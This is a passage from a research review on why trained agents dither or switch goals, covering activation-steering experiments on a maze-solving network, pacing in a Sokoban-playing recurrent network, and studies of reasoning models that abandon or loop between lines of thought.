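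The evidence for the other straight-line distance, from the decision square to the cheese, is much weaker. This distance correlates strongly (0.886) with the number of steps between the same squares, which makes their effects hard to separate. Peli Grietzer, who ran the statistics, found that leaving it out did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three measurements to 13 versions of the network, including the fifth. The effect of this distance disappeared in three versions and reversed in one, while the effects of the other two measurements kept the same direction in all 13.

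Experimental evidence also suggests that the number of steps to the cheese affects the mouse's choice. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse became less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision square.

A single objective might still account for much of this. Grietzer described an agent that gains value every turn, with more value the closer it is to the corner, and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. The agent doesn't take into account that reaching the cheese ends the run. He doubted that this model would match the data in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

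### Stopping short of the corner

In several mazes the mouse heads broadly towards the top right but settles well below the 5×5 region. The researchers had expected two goals and at first dismissed these mazes as exceptions. They later concluded that the network's tendencies were more complex than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner".

This is the closest the published results come to hovering, but they don't show what the mouse is doing there. It may have a third tendency, such as going right, that is satisfied where it stops. Opposing pulls may balance at that point, like the fading pulls in the corridor, or the arrows in two neighboring squares may point at each other. The final position would be much the same in each case. A record of the moves would help by showing whether the mouse stands still or paces between two squares.

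### Removing the cheese's pull

The strongest evidence that the network contains separable influences comes from changing its activations, the numbers it computes between the input image and the action probabilities. The researchers worked with a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations.

The researchers made a "cheese vector" for each maze by running the network with the mouse on its starting square, running it again on the same image without the cheese, and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted this fixed vector from the network's activations wherever the mouse went in that maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the cheese branch at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of taking the corner branch rose substantially, while the probability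 of doing anything else, such as going back towards the start, hardly changed.

Adding the vector did very little. If it represented a general appetite for cheese, adding it should have drawn the mouse to the cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the image, rather than reducing an appetite for it. Adding the vector would then have no effect, because the network already registers the cheese in that place.

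Two further results support the idea that subtracting the vector hides the cheese. The vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In several mazes, subtracting the vector changed the arrows in the same way as removing the cheese. The match wasn't perfect in every maze, so this description is only approximate.

To rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would stop the mouse from seeking cheese, the researchers also added random numbers of similar magnitude to the same activations. The arrows became short and scattered and no longer formed a path to anything.

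With the cheese vector subtracted, the mouse still navigates the maze to the top right, whereas the random vector damages its ability to go anywhere. The contrast is clear, but the researchers judged the random case from a plot and did not measure how often the mouse turned back.

### Strengthening the pull of the corner

To make the "top-right vector", the researchers edited a maze so that the mouse could get closer to the true corner of the image, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to take the corner branch. In a maze where it had settled low on the right-hand side, it now went to the top-right corner. A vector from one maze often worked in others. But subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and adding a large enough multiple of it disordered the arrows in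 much the same way as the random numbers did.

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time makes the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the extreme top right. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two vectors didn't interfere with each other, since training hadn't prepared the network for such changes.

The researchers could remove one pull and leave the mouse able to follow the other, which competing influences would explain but a general control failure would not. These influences need not be two independent drives, since a single planner that valued both the cheese and the corner would also head for the corner if it stopped registering the cheese.

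Both changes in the combined experiment favour the corner, so together they make the choice more one-sided. A better test for dithering would be to adjust their strengths until the two branches were equally likely, and then check whether the mouse turned back.

### Moving the target inside the network

The researchers looked through the 128 channels and found 11 in which the high values moved with the cheese. In channel 55, the value at the cheese's position is normally about 0.6. When they set a single number elsewhere in that channel to 5.5, the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, so the corner evidently still attracted the mouse.

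To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route from the start to each square. This gives a typical probability per step, so longer routes don't automatically score lower. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

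These scores allow for a lot of hesitation. At 0.65 per step, the mouse has about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move or a pause. It could still arrive after correcting itself, but the score doesn't distinguish a brief pause from a change of direction.

The researchers next checked whether the 11 channels carry anything besides the cheese's position. They replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze and recorded whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the second maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly transmit the cheese's position, but they seem to carry some other information as well.

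A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese in the second maze was at a random position and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. This average can hide large changes on a few important squares, including the decision square.

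### Shards, beliefs and motives

The project's supervisor, Alex Turner, advocates shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward. In this theory, those computations normally become separate influences, or shards, rather than a single objective, and each shard is most active in situations like those where it led to reward. The mouse would have a cheese shard, a corner shard and perhaps others, and the balance between them would depend on the maze.

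The theory made a prediction before the project began. Turner proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered in addition to the walking distance, because the cheese had usually been close by when the mouse earned its reward. The first batch of data showed this effect, but the second batch failed to reproduce it. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a follow-up on the same network, quotes the usual definition of shards as "contextually activated decision influences" but points out that nobody has a precise account of what a shard is inside a network.

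One objection is that the 11 channels may encode only a belief about where the cheese is, and no motive to reach it. An agent that sought only cheese would also walk to the wrong place if it had false information about the cheese's position. The experiments on channel 55 would then show that the researchers could mislead the network, but not that they had changed what it pursues.

The researchers gave two answers to this objection. First, different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which would not happen if they only shared a record of the cheese's position. Second, they use "motivation" as shorthand for the whole chain of computation that moves the mouse towards a target, including any signal that marks the target's position. The second answer explains their use of the word, but the objection still applies for anyone who wants to change an agent's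 aims without changing its beliefs.

The top-right vector can be interpreted in the same two ways. It comes from comparing mazes that differ in how close the mouse can get to the corner, so adding it may make the network respond as if a better route to the corner existed. An agent that valued being high and far to the right, with a bonus for cheese, would then head for the corner without any change in its values.

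The distinction matters less for the mouse's behaviour at a fork. Information about the cheese favours one branch, some other tendency favours the other, and the experiments can change which branch the mouse takes. They can't show whether the network combines the two in one evaluation or keeps them as separate drives.

Grietzer also weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities change with its position in the maze. If so, it could set off towards one target and come to favour the other on the way. He noted that data from decision squares alone can't test this, because they record a single moment in each maze. The arrow plots could test it, because they cover every square.

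### How far the cheese's pull reaches

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* looked at this kind of dependence on position in 15×15 mazes with no inner walls, which are very different from anything in training. Without cheese, the arrows pointed clearly to the top right only near edges and corners, and had no consistent direction in the middle. Adding cheese strongly changed the arrows nearby but barely affected those far away.

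The network nevertheless contained information about the cheese throughout its layers, wherever the mouse was. The study trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a layer's activations whether there was cheese in the maze. Given enough activations, the probes were almost perfectly accurate at nearly every layer, and still about 90% accurate at the final layer, which produces the action probabilities. The study had predicted that later layers would lose this information when the mouse was far from the cheese, but they retained it.

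To see how distance affected the signal, the study compared activations with and without cheese in the bottom-left corner, moving the mouse farther away along the diagonal. In the later layers, the difference was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and considerably smaller when it was about four diagonal squares away. This range matched the area in which the arrows changed.

The cheese's pull grows stronger as the mouse approaches, whereas the pulls that trapped the agent in the corridor weakened as it approached its target. Each step towards the cheese makes another more likely, so a mouse that gets close should commit to it. Aimless movement is more plausible in the middle of an open maze, where neither target has much influence. The lack of a strong pull would then explain the wandering, and the presence of a second target would not.

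The study's limits weaken this inference. It examined one network at one maze size, and its comparisons of activations are correlational. In ordinary mazes, walls leave the mouse only two or three ways to go, so a weak preference in open space may never show up as wandering.

### Two outputs with different proxies

The maze network also estimates value, so its actor and critic could disagree as they did in CoinRun, the only game in which Langosco and colleagues tested for this. They compared the CoinRun critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic, like the actor, had not learned to track the source of the reward.

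Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation, because the actor might still pursue a different goal.

The mouse's choice between cheese and corner appears in the policy's probabilities, and the value output doesn't move the mouse, so it would be a mistake to read this split into that choice. The follow-up study found that the layer most sensitive to nearby cheese was the fully connected one just before the value output, and suggested that it encodes how much the cheese is worth. But that layer also feeds the policy, so its activity can't show which of the two outputs uses the signal.

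### What nobody has counted

These studies measured where the mouse ended up, how likely it was to take each action, and what changed inside the network. None counted how often the mouse switched targets during a run, and there appears to be no published count for this network.

The number of times the mouse turns back can't be inferred from its destination or from the probabilities at the fork. Suppose a mouse at the decision square takes the cheese branch 80% of the time and the corner branch 20% of the time. If it always continues to the end of the branch it enters, it never turns back. If it instead returns to the fork 90% of the time after one step into either branch, and otherwise continues to the end, it turns back nine times on average before it commits. In both cases, it reaches the cheese in 80% of runs and the corner in 20%.

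Langosco and colleagues ran another maze experiment with the same limitation. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, each of which matched half of the original target. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, and it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The result shows that the agent usually favoured colour over shape, but not whether it hesitated first.

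*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze task as "Cheese in the Corner", with mazes of a fixed size and randomly placed blocks. In this version, the best possible score goes to an agent that takes a shortest path to the cheese. Extra steps would be one sign of wavering, although a mouse that walked steadily to the corner first would also take them.

*Agents and Devices* (2018), which predates the network, describes a method for detecting switches between goals. The method scores how well a path fits every possible sequence of goals. In its model, the agent changes goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise keeps the current one. The probability of no change in T steps is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1). A sequence with one change at step s is s times less probable than that, even before accounting for which new goal the agent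 picked. The method will therefore infer a change at step 20 only if the change makes the observed moves at least 20 times more probable.

Langosco and colleagues used a related formula, in which each path has a single objective with no switching, to separate goal misgeneralization from lost capability in a small grid world. If a mouse walked most of the way to the cheese, then turned around and went to the corner, its path would fit either destination poorly, and the formula might class it with agents that have no goal.

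Finding the maze network's average number of reversals would not require new runs. Because the network has no memory, its action probabilities on every square determine that average exactly, as they did in the corridor. The researchers already computed those probabilities to draw their arrows. If the reversals were concentrated around decision squares and disappeared when the cheese vector was subtracted, that would be good evidence that the two pulls cause them. Reversals that continued without the cheese would need another explanation.

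## The Sokoban network that paces before it acts

The maze network has no memory, so pausing at a fork can't help it choose. A network with memory could use the extra time, and one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban seems to do so. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle before it pushes anything. Most of this circling appears to be useful deliberation, although we would class it as dithering if we judged by the number of reversals.

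In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box pushed against an outer wall can only slide along that wall. A single push can therefore make the level unsolvable, if it leaves a box in a corner that isn't a target or against an outer wall with no free target along it.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network they had trained on 900,000 levels. Each level is a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The reward is +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off, +10 for finishing the level, and −0.1 for every step. Before discounting, a level solved in 30 steps yields a total of 11. A level that becomes unsolvable with two boxes on targets yields −10 by the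 time limit of 120 steps, so one careless push can reduce the total reward far more than a few wasted steps.

### A plan in the hidden state

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, DRC(3,3), in 2019. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It carries a hidden state, a set of numbers, from one step to the next, so it can build on its earlier computation. It has no built-in search procedure or model of how boxes move. After two billion steps of training, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set called "medium".

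Taufeeque and colleagues found that the hidden state contains a plan. They trained a probe, like those in the follow-up study of the maze network, to use the hidden state's numbers at each square to predict which way a box would next leave that square. It predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

They then edited the numbers so that the probe read a different direction, and the box moved in the new direction in about 49% of cases. The edits seemed to work only when the new direction wouldn't obviously make the level unsolvable. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked.

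*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with another DRC agent. In levels built with a short route and a long one, editing the agent's last layer made it walk the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along the long route in 80.6%.

The plan takes time to form. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this by giving the network "thinking steps", in which they showed it the same image again and discarded the move it chose. With each thinking step, the decoded plan grew longer and matched the network's later moves more closely. Six thinking steps at the start turned 6.9% of levels from failures into successes, and 2.2% from successes into failures. Without the extra steps, on the levels that needed them, the network put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

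### Circling without touching a box

In normal play the network has no "wait" action. On some levels it walks away from a square and returns without pushing a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. This leaves the puzzle unchanged, but a four-step cycle incurs a penalty of 0.4 and delays every later reward.

They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, after merging any that overlapped. The levels were new to the network and harder than most of its training levels, but they came from the same collection and followed the same format. Pacing is therefore part of how the network plays familiar kinds of level, not a reaction to strange surroundings.

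Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. Random slips in choosing moves would occur throughout a level, so they can't explain this pattern. The timing is weak evidence of deliberation, though, because a network with no plan yet might also wander.

The researchers next examined the decoded plans on a set of hard levels. They compared each step inside a cycle with a step at the same point in another run, where the network wasn't pacing. They scored the plans by F1, which is 100% when a plan contains exactly the pushes the network goes on to make.

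| Decoded plan | Pacing | Not pacing |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start of a cycle, or at a matched step | 51% | 68% |
| Rise in F1 score per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The network therefore paces when its plan is poor, not idly after its plan is settled. The researchers matched the steps by time, so early play alone doesn't explain the faster improvement. But a worse plan has more room to improve, which could explain some of the difference. The two distributions also overlap, and in some cycles the plan improved no faster than usual.

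If pacing gives the network time to compute, then giving it that time before it moves should make pacing unnecessary. Adding six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. A fault that depended only on the image, such as a pair of facing arrows, would have persisted through the thinking steps, because the image stayed the same.

In a more precise version of this experiment, the researchers stepped in just as the network would have begun a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution to a training level. On those levels, the cycle evidently did nothing except give the network more time.

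In both experiments, the network could also be circling as a side effect of having an unfinished plan, and stopping once the plan is ready. Time to compute without moving would end the circling in that case too.

Retraining gives better evidence on this point. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of the network with a "do nothing" action, which carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, while a move still carried a penalty of 0.1. The networks used this action more often when its penalty was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. They had replaced some of the circling with waiting, which would be surprising if the circling were only leftover error. The share of medium levels solved fell from 70% to 60% across these versions, which the researchers describe as similar performance.

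None of this requires the network to keep track of its own pacing. A probe trained to detect cycles from the network's hidden state had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. "Deliberate" here means that training favoured the delay because it helped. Designers can also explicitly give an agent the choice between acting and simulating a path, as *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* does.

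Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without a hidden state. Its plan was readable too, but didn't improve over successive steps because the network recomputed it from each new image. Pacing can't give such a network extra time to plan. The same is true of the maze-solving mouse, so if it turns back at a fork, something other than deliberation must be the cause.

Rats at a choice point often turn their heads back and forth between the options, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats without brain damage did this more before they had located a reward than afterwards. Hasz and Redish (2018), in a *Corrigendum* to their study of a two-step task, reported that it became less common at the first choice point as rats repeated a choice. Like pacing, it happens most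 while the choice is unsettled. Near a fork, activity in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region that maps its surroundings, also alternates between the left and right arms, which some researchers have taken as a sign that the rat is weighing its options. But Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found similar alternation in rats foraging in an open arena, and even during sleep. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, found it at a corner where the rat could go only one way, although their recordings came from a single animal. The alternating signal is therefore poor evidence of deliberation, but these findings don't settle what the head movements mean.

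### Cycles that deliberation doesn't explain

About a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps. Some may be accidents, and others may occur on levels where six steps weren't enough. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller network, DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs through it once per move. Thinking steps removed only about 60% of its early cycles, and the researchers concluded that the smaller network makes more accidental ones. But it also does much less computation in each thinking step, so six steps may have helped it less.

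Thinking steps don't always shorten the network's route. In one level, the network wandered back and forth several times before its first push without thinking steps, but went straight to a box with them. In another, the thinking steps led it to push the boxes in a worse order and backtrack between them. It solved both levels with or without the thinking steps.

Once a level is locked, the network circles until time runs out, and more computation can't help because no solution exists. When no further box can reach a target, every harmless move reduces the reward by 0.1 and leads to the same result, so the action gap between those moves is zero. This resembles the chess program's shuffling in won positions, except that the network has already lost. The retraining experiment's step counts exclude cycles after the last box placement, because otherwise the totals would have depended largely on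 the time limit.

The network can also oscillate endlessly between two plans. In one level, it puts a box on a target, takes it off, puts a second box on the same target, takes that off, and starts again. Each removal cancels the reward for the placement, and the steps in between reduce the total further. This cycling isn't useful deliberation, because the network repeatedly undoes its own progress. It is rare, and the network usually matches boxes to targets correctly.

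### Two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues also built a level with one box beside a target and two equally good routes for the character. The network walked three steps to the right, returned to the start, and went left, which looks just like dithering at a fork. The detour added six steps and reduced the score by 0.6 points.

Editing the hidden state on the first step to favour the right-hand route made the network take that route and keep to it. The same edit for the left-hand route sent it left without the detour. Since a small change to the stored plan was enough to make the network commit, this suggests that the original reversal came from an unsettled plan, not from an inability to walk either route. However, the test used a single handmade level, simpler than anything in the network's training.

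The edits don't make every choice permanent. In a nearly empty level, the researchers used them to impose a roundabout route for the first four steps. As soon as they stopped, the network found a shorter route and followed it. This switch shouldn't count as indecision, because the network had a good reason to change its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign in the hidden state of separate value estimates for separate plans, which one might expect if the two routes were tied in value. A probe on the whole grid could recover the critic's value estimate almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares the character was going to visit. Probes on individual squares were less accurate.

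They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and choosing the best. Bush and colleagues, however, interpret similar behaviour as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. In their examples, the agent first plans to push a box along an obvious route, then switches to a longer one when the obvious route turns out to be blocked. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since an agent could reject a blocked route without comparing the values of two complete plans.

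### How one plan beats another

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the DRC(3,3) network builds its plan. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the level. The paper calls 59 of them path channels. In most of these, a high value on a square means that a box or the character will leave that square in a particular direction.

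At the start of a level, the network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. With each pass through the layers, it extends these marks forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they join. Walls produce negative values, which can spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route replaces it. This would explain the abandoned routes that Bush and colleagues saw. Extra time helps because a long route takes several passes to complete.

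When a box on a square could move in either of two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and the one with the higher value wins. The researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes had similar values at first, but within about two steps one had displaced the other. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Counting how often the agent turns back after this cut would show whether two active plans are enough to make it waver.

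Small inequalities in the network's weights break the tie, because the "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the "right" ones. The bias is arbitrary but useful, like the rule "go left if equal" in the corridor. The suppression appeared after 19 million of the two billion training steps. Most of the four other networks trained from different random starting points had similar connections.

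The network sometimes chooses the plan with the lower reward. In another test, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because that route's values were stronger when it reached the target. When the researchers left the long route three squares short and the short one two squares short, the network chose the short one. It normally chooses shorter routes because they take fewer passes to complete, and it doesn't compare their lengths.

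Taufeeque and colleagues liken the activations in the path channels to value estimates because they favour some moves over others. But the activations don't fall as a route gets longer, even though each extra step reduces the reward by 0.1. Two routes could therefore have similar activations but different rewards, or the reverse. Someone who looked only at the critic's value estimates could miss a near-tie that affects what the network does.

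This mechanism doesn't yet explain why the character took three steps right and then went back. The researchers demonstrated suppression between routes for a box, whereas that reversal concerned the character's own route. They also report two kinds of switching that they can't explain. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which looks like a change of plan but is efficient because it saves walking. In other cases, moving the character or changing an obstacle by a single square changes which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason. If the character's own first steps can have the same effect, they could make the network reverse its choice.

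## Reasoning models that switch or circle between lines of thought

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It writes much of its reasoning in ordinary text, called its chain of thought, whereas researchers needed probes to read the Sokoban network's plan. The model writes this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the problem and on everything written so far, so the text also serves as the model's memory. A long chain often contains several attempts at the same problem, some abandoned halfway.

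Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call each of these attempts a "thought". A switch is a move from one thought to the next, such as from treating a pair of equations as algebra to treating them as curves on a graph. Words such as "alternatively" often mark a switch, but they can also be filler. The researchers therefore collected such expressions by hand, then had another language model find them in each response and judge whether the line of reasoning had changed.

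A reasoning model can go wrong by leaving a good line of thought too early or by returning to one that has already failed. Most of the evidence for both faults comes from math contest problems, which are familiar inputs for these models, so neither fault requires inputs unlike the training data.

### Leaving a good thought too early

Wang and colleagues mainly tested two open models with visible chains of thought, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. On average, the models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. In one wrong response, QwQ went through 25 thoughts in 7,681 tokens and then guessed. Two conventional models, which don't write long chains of thought, wrote about the same amount whether their answers were right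 or wrong.

A model with no workable idea would also switch often. To check for this, the researchers gave two other models the correct answer and asked whether each thought could lead to it. They counted a thought as correct if at least one judge was fully confident that it could. By this standard, over 70% of the wrong responses contained a correct thought, often among the first few. They called the failure to follow up such thoughts "underthinking".

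The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In a check on 90 thoughts of known quality, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of the incorrect ones. If these errors were independent, a response with ten incorrect thoughts would have an 87% chance of having at least one judged correct.

The underthinking score depends on the same judgements. If a wrong response has T tokens and its first correct thought ends at token T̂, the response scores 1 − T̂/T. A response with no correct thought scores 0, and the scores are averaged over all wrong responses. QwQ's first thought in the example above was promising and ended at token 411, so that response scores 0.946. On AIME 2024, the average was 65% for QwQ and 37% for DeepSeek-R1. The score doesn't count switches, so a response that switches once, early, can score as high as one that switches 24 times.

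### Penalising the words that mark a switch

To encourage models to stay with a thought, Wang and colleagues changed how they choose each token. A model gives every possible token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The penalty lowers the logits of switching words near the start of a thought:

ẑ(v) = z(v) − α if v is a switching word and t < Ψ + β; otherwise ẑ(v) = z(v)

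Here z(v) is the original logit of token v, t is the current position in the text, and Ψ is the position where the current thought began. The researchers set the strength α to 3 and the duration β to 600 tokens, after which the penalty ends. At a temperature of 1, subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by about 20, so a 50% chance of writing "alternatively" falls to about 5%.

| Model and test | Accuracy without and with the penalty | Switching words per response |
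|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate-level science | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but the largest gain came with the smallest drop in switching words. That is hard to explain if less switching alone caused the gains, although the tests differ in difficulty. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea didn't help, and its accuracy on AIME fell slightly to 72.4%.

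A blanket penalty on switching also discourages a model from leaving a bad idea. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene only when the abandoned thought was promising. When the model switches, a separate network, trained to judge reasoning steps, scores the thought the model has just left. If the score is above 0.7, the program deletes the new thought, returns to the old one and adds a prompt to explore it further. It does this at most three times per problem.

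The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, the intervention raised the accuracy of the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under the penalty on switching words. It raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 79.5% to 86.7%. On AIME 2025, intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three, lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 20.0% to 18.9%.

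These gains depend on the exact threshold. At 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, the smallest model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and QwQ-32B scored 73.3%, which is worse than without SmartSwitch. Such a small change should hardly matter if the method reliably recognised good thoughts. The AIME scores reported at 0.70 also all equal a whole number of problems out of 30. Zhang and colleagues describe them as averages over 32 responses per problem, but such averages would rarely all match whole numbers of problems, so some may be single runs.

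In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to commit to promising thoughts. They split the model's responses into thoughts, then gave it the problem with only one of those thoughts and had it continue to an answer while they suppressed words such as "wait" and "but". If the answer was right, they trained the model to make this continuation more likely relative to what it had originally written after that thought.

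This reduced the average number of tokens by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points across four models and four tests, three in mathematics and one in programming. The penalty on switching words, tested on the same models, changed the average length by at most 1.3%. The penalty may therefore remove the words that mark a switch more than the switching itself.

Training a model to commit to a line of thought could make it persist with bad ideas. Peng and colleagues tested for this by making models continue from first thoughts that were wrong. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B did so in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. But the preferred examples were usually much shorter than the ones they replaced. The training method adjusts for length, but the models may still have partly learned to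 be brief.

### Whether switching causes the errors

Reasoning models switch between lines of thought more often on harder problems, and they also get more of those problems wrong. Comparing how often they switch in all right answers and all wrong ones therefore can't separate the effect of switching from the effect of difficulty.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 responses per question from each of ten models and compared responses to the same question. They had another model draw each chain of thought as a graph, marking the steps on abandoned branches. In all ten models, responses with a larger share of abandoned steps were more likely to be wrong, in both mathematics and science. Deleting the abandoned branches from incorrect chains significantly raised accuracy, so a failed attempt evidently influences what the model writes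 after it. If the branch was hopeless, the model was still right to leave it, and the harm came from the abandoned text that remained in the chain.

A switch is premature only if the abandoned branch could have succeeded. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-8B's responses to logic grids, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems, for which software can check whether a branch can still succeed. When switching words were used to flag underthinking, about half of the flagged steps left a branch that could no longer succeed, so a penalty on those words would block justified switches about as often as premature ones.

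Abandoning a branch that could still succeed barely affected whether the final answer was correct. The odds of a wrong answer were 1.07 times those of responses of the same length without such a switch. The odds were about ten times higher when the model committed to an answer that contradicted the task or its own results. Abandoning a good branch mainly delayed the answer, since the model typically spent about 21% of its tokens elsewhere before coming back.

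These figures may understate the harm. They compare responses of equal length, so they leave out any errors that switching causes by making responses longer. Human reviewers also confirmed only 32% of the steps that Li and colleagues had flagged as underthinking, partly because they could seldom tell from the text whether an abandoned line of thought could still have worked. If many of the flags were wrong, the true effect would be larger.

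*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that suppressing words such as "wait" and "alternatively" saved about 1,000 tokens per response on MATH-500 problems and hardly changed accuracy at any level of difficulty. Premature switching seems to waste many tokens but cause only some of the errors that accompany it.

### Returning to a thought that has failed

A model may also reject a thought for good reason and then return to it without new evidence. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) defines a reasoning loop as repeatedly resuming from a step the model has already rejected. The paper examined failed responses to AIME 2025 problems by three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models trained on text it generated. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, 83% of the smallest model's failed responses contained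 a loop, compared with 52% and 44% for the two larger ones. With random sampling, the figures were 48%, 38% and 28%.

Their theory explains why such loops are wasteful. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, an attempt succeeds only about 1% of the time. Starting over after each failure would take 87 attempts on average. The model can do better if each rejection makes it less likely to repeat the rejected step, but in a loop, rejections have no lasting effect. When rejections do last, finding the earliest mistake rules out everything that would have followed from it, and the number of attempts needed grows fairly slowly with the length of the solution. If the model rejects only late steps, it keeps re-entering the same wrong approach, and the number can grow exponentially.

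*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter criterion based on the text alone, counting a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. This catches any kind of repetition, including some unrelated to a choice between plans, but in some of the paper's examples the text repeats because the model keeps making the same choice.

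In one of these, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of a sum, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It repeated this about five more times. The researchers then had QwQ-32B, the "teacher" whose text OpenThinker3 was trained on, continue from the first contradiction five separate times, and it corrected the mistake each time.

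At temperature zero, looping on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 was common, and it varied with model size and difficulty:

| Comparison | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 76%, 49%, 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30%, 4% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B on the 20 hardest and 20 easiest problems | 51%, 13% |

A student model that had perfectly learned its teacher's probabilities would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a major cause of looping. Unlike the other models, the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept writing that they were about to present it, which is a control failure that doesn't involve a second plan.

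### How an easy step can beat the right one

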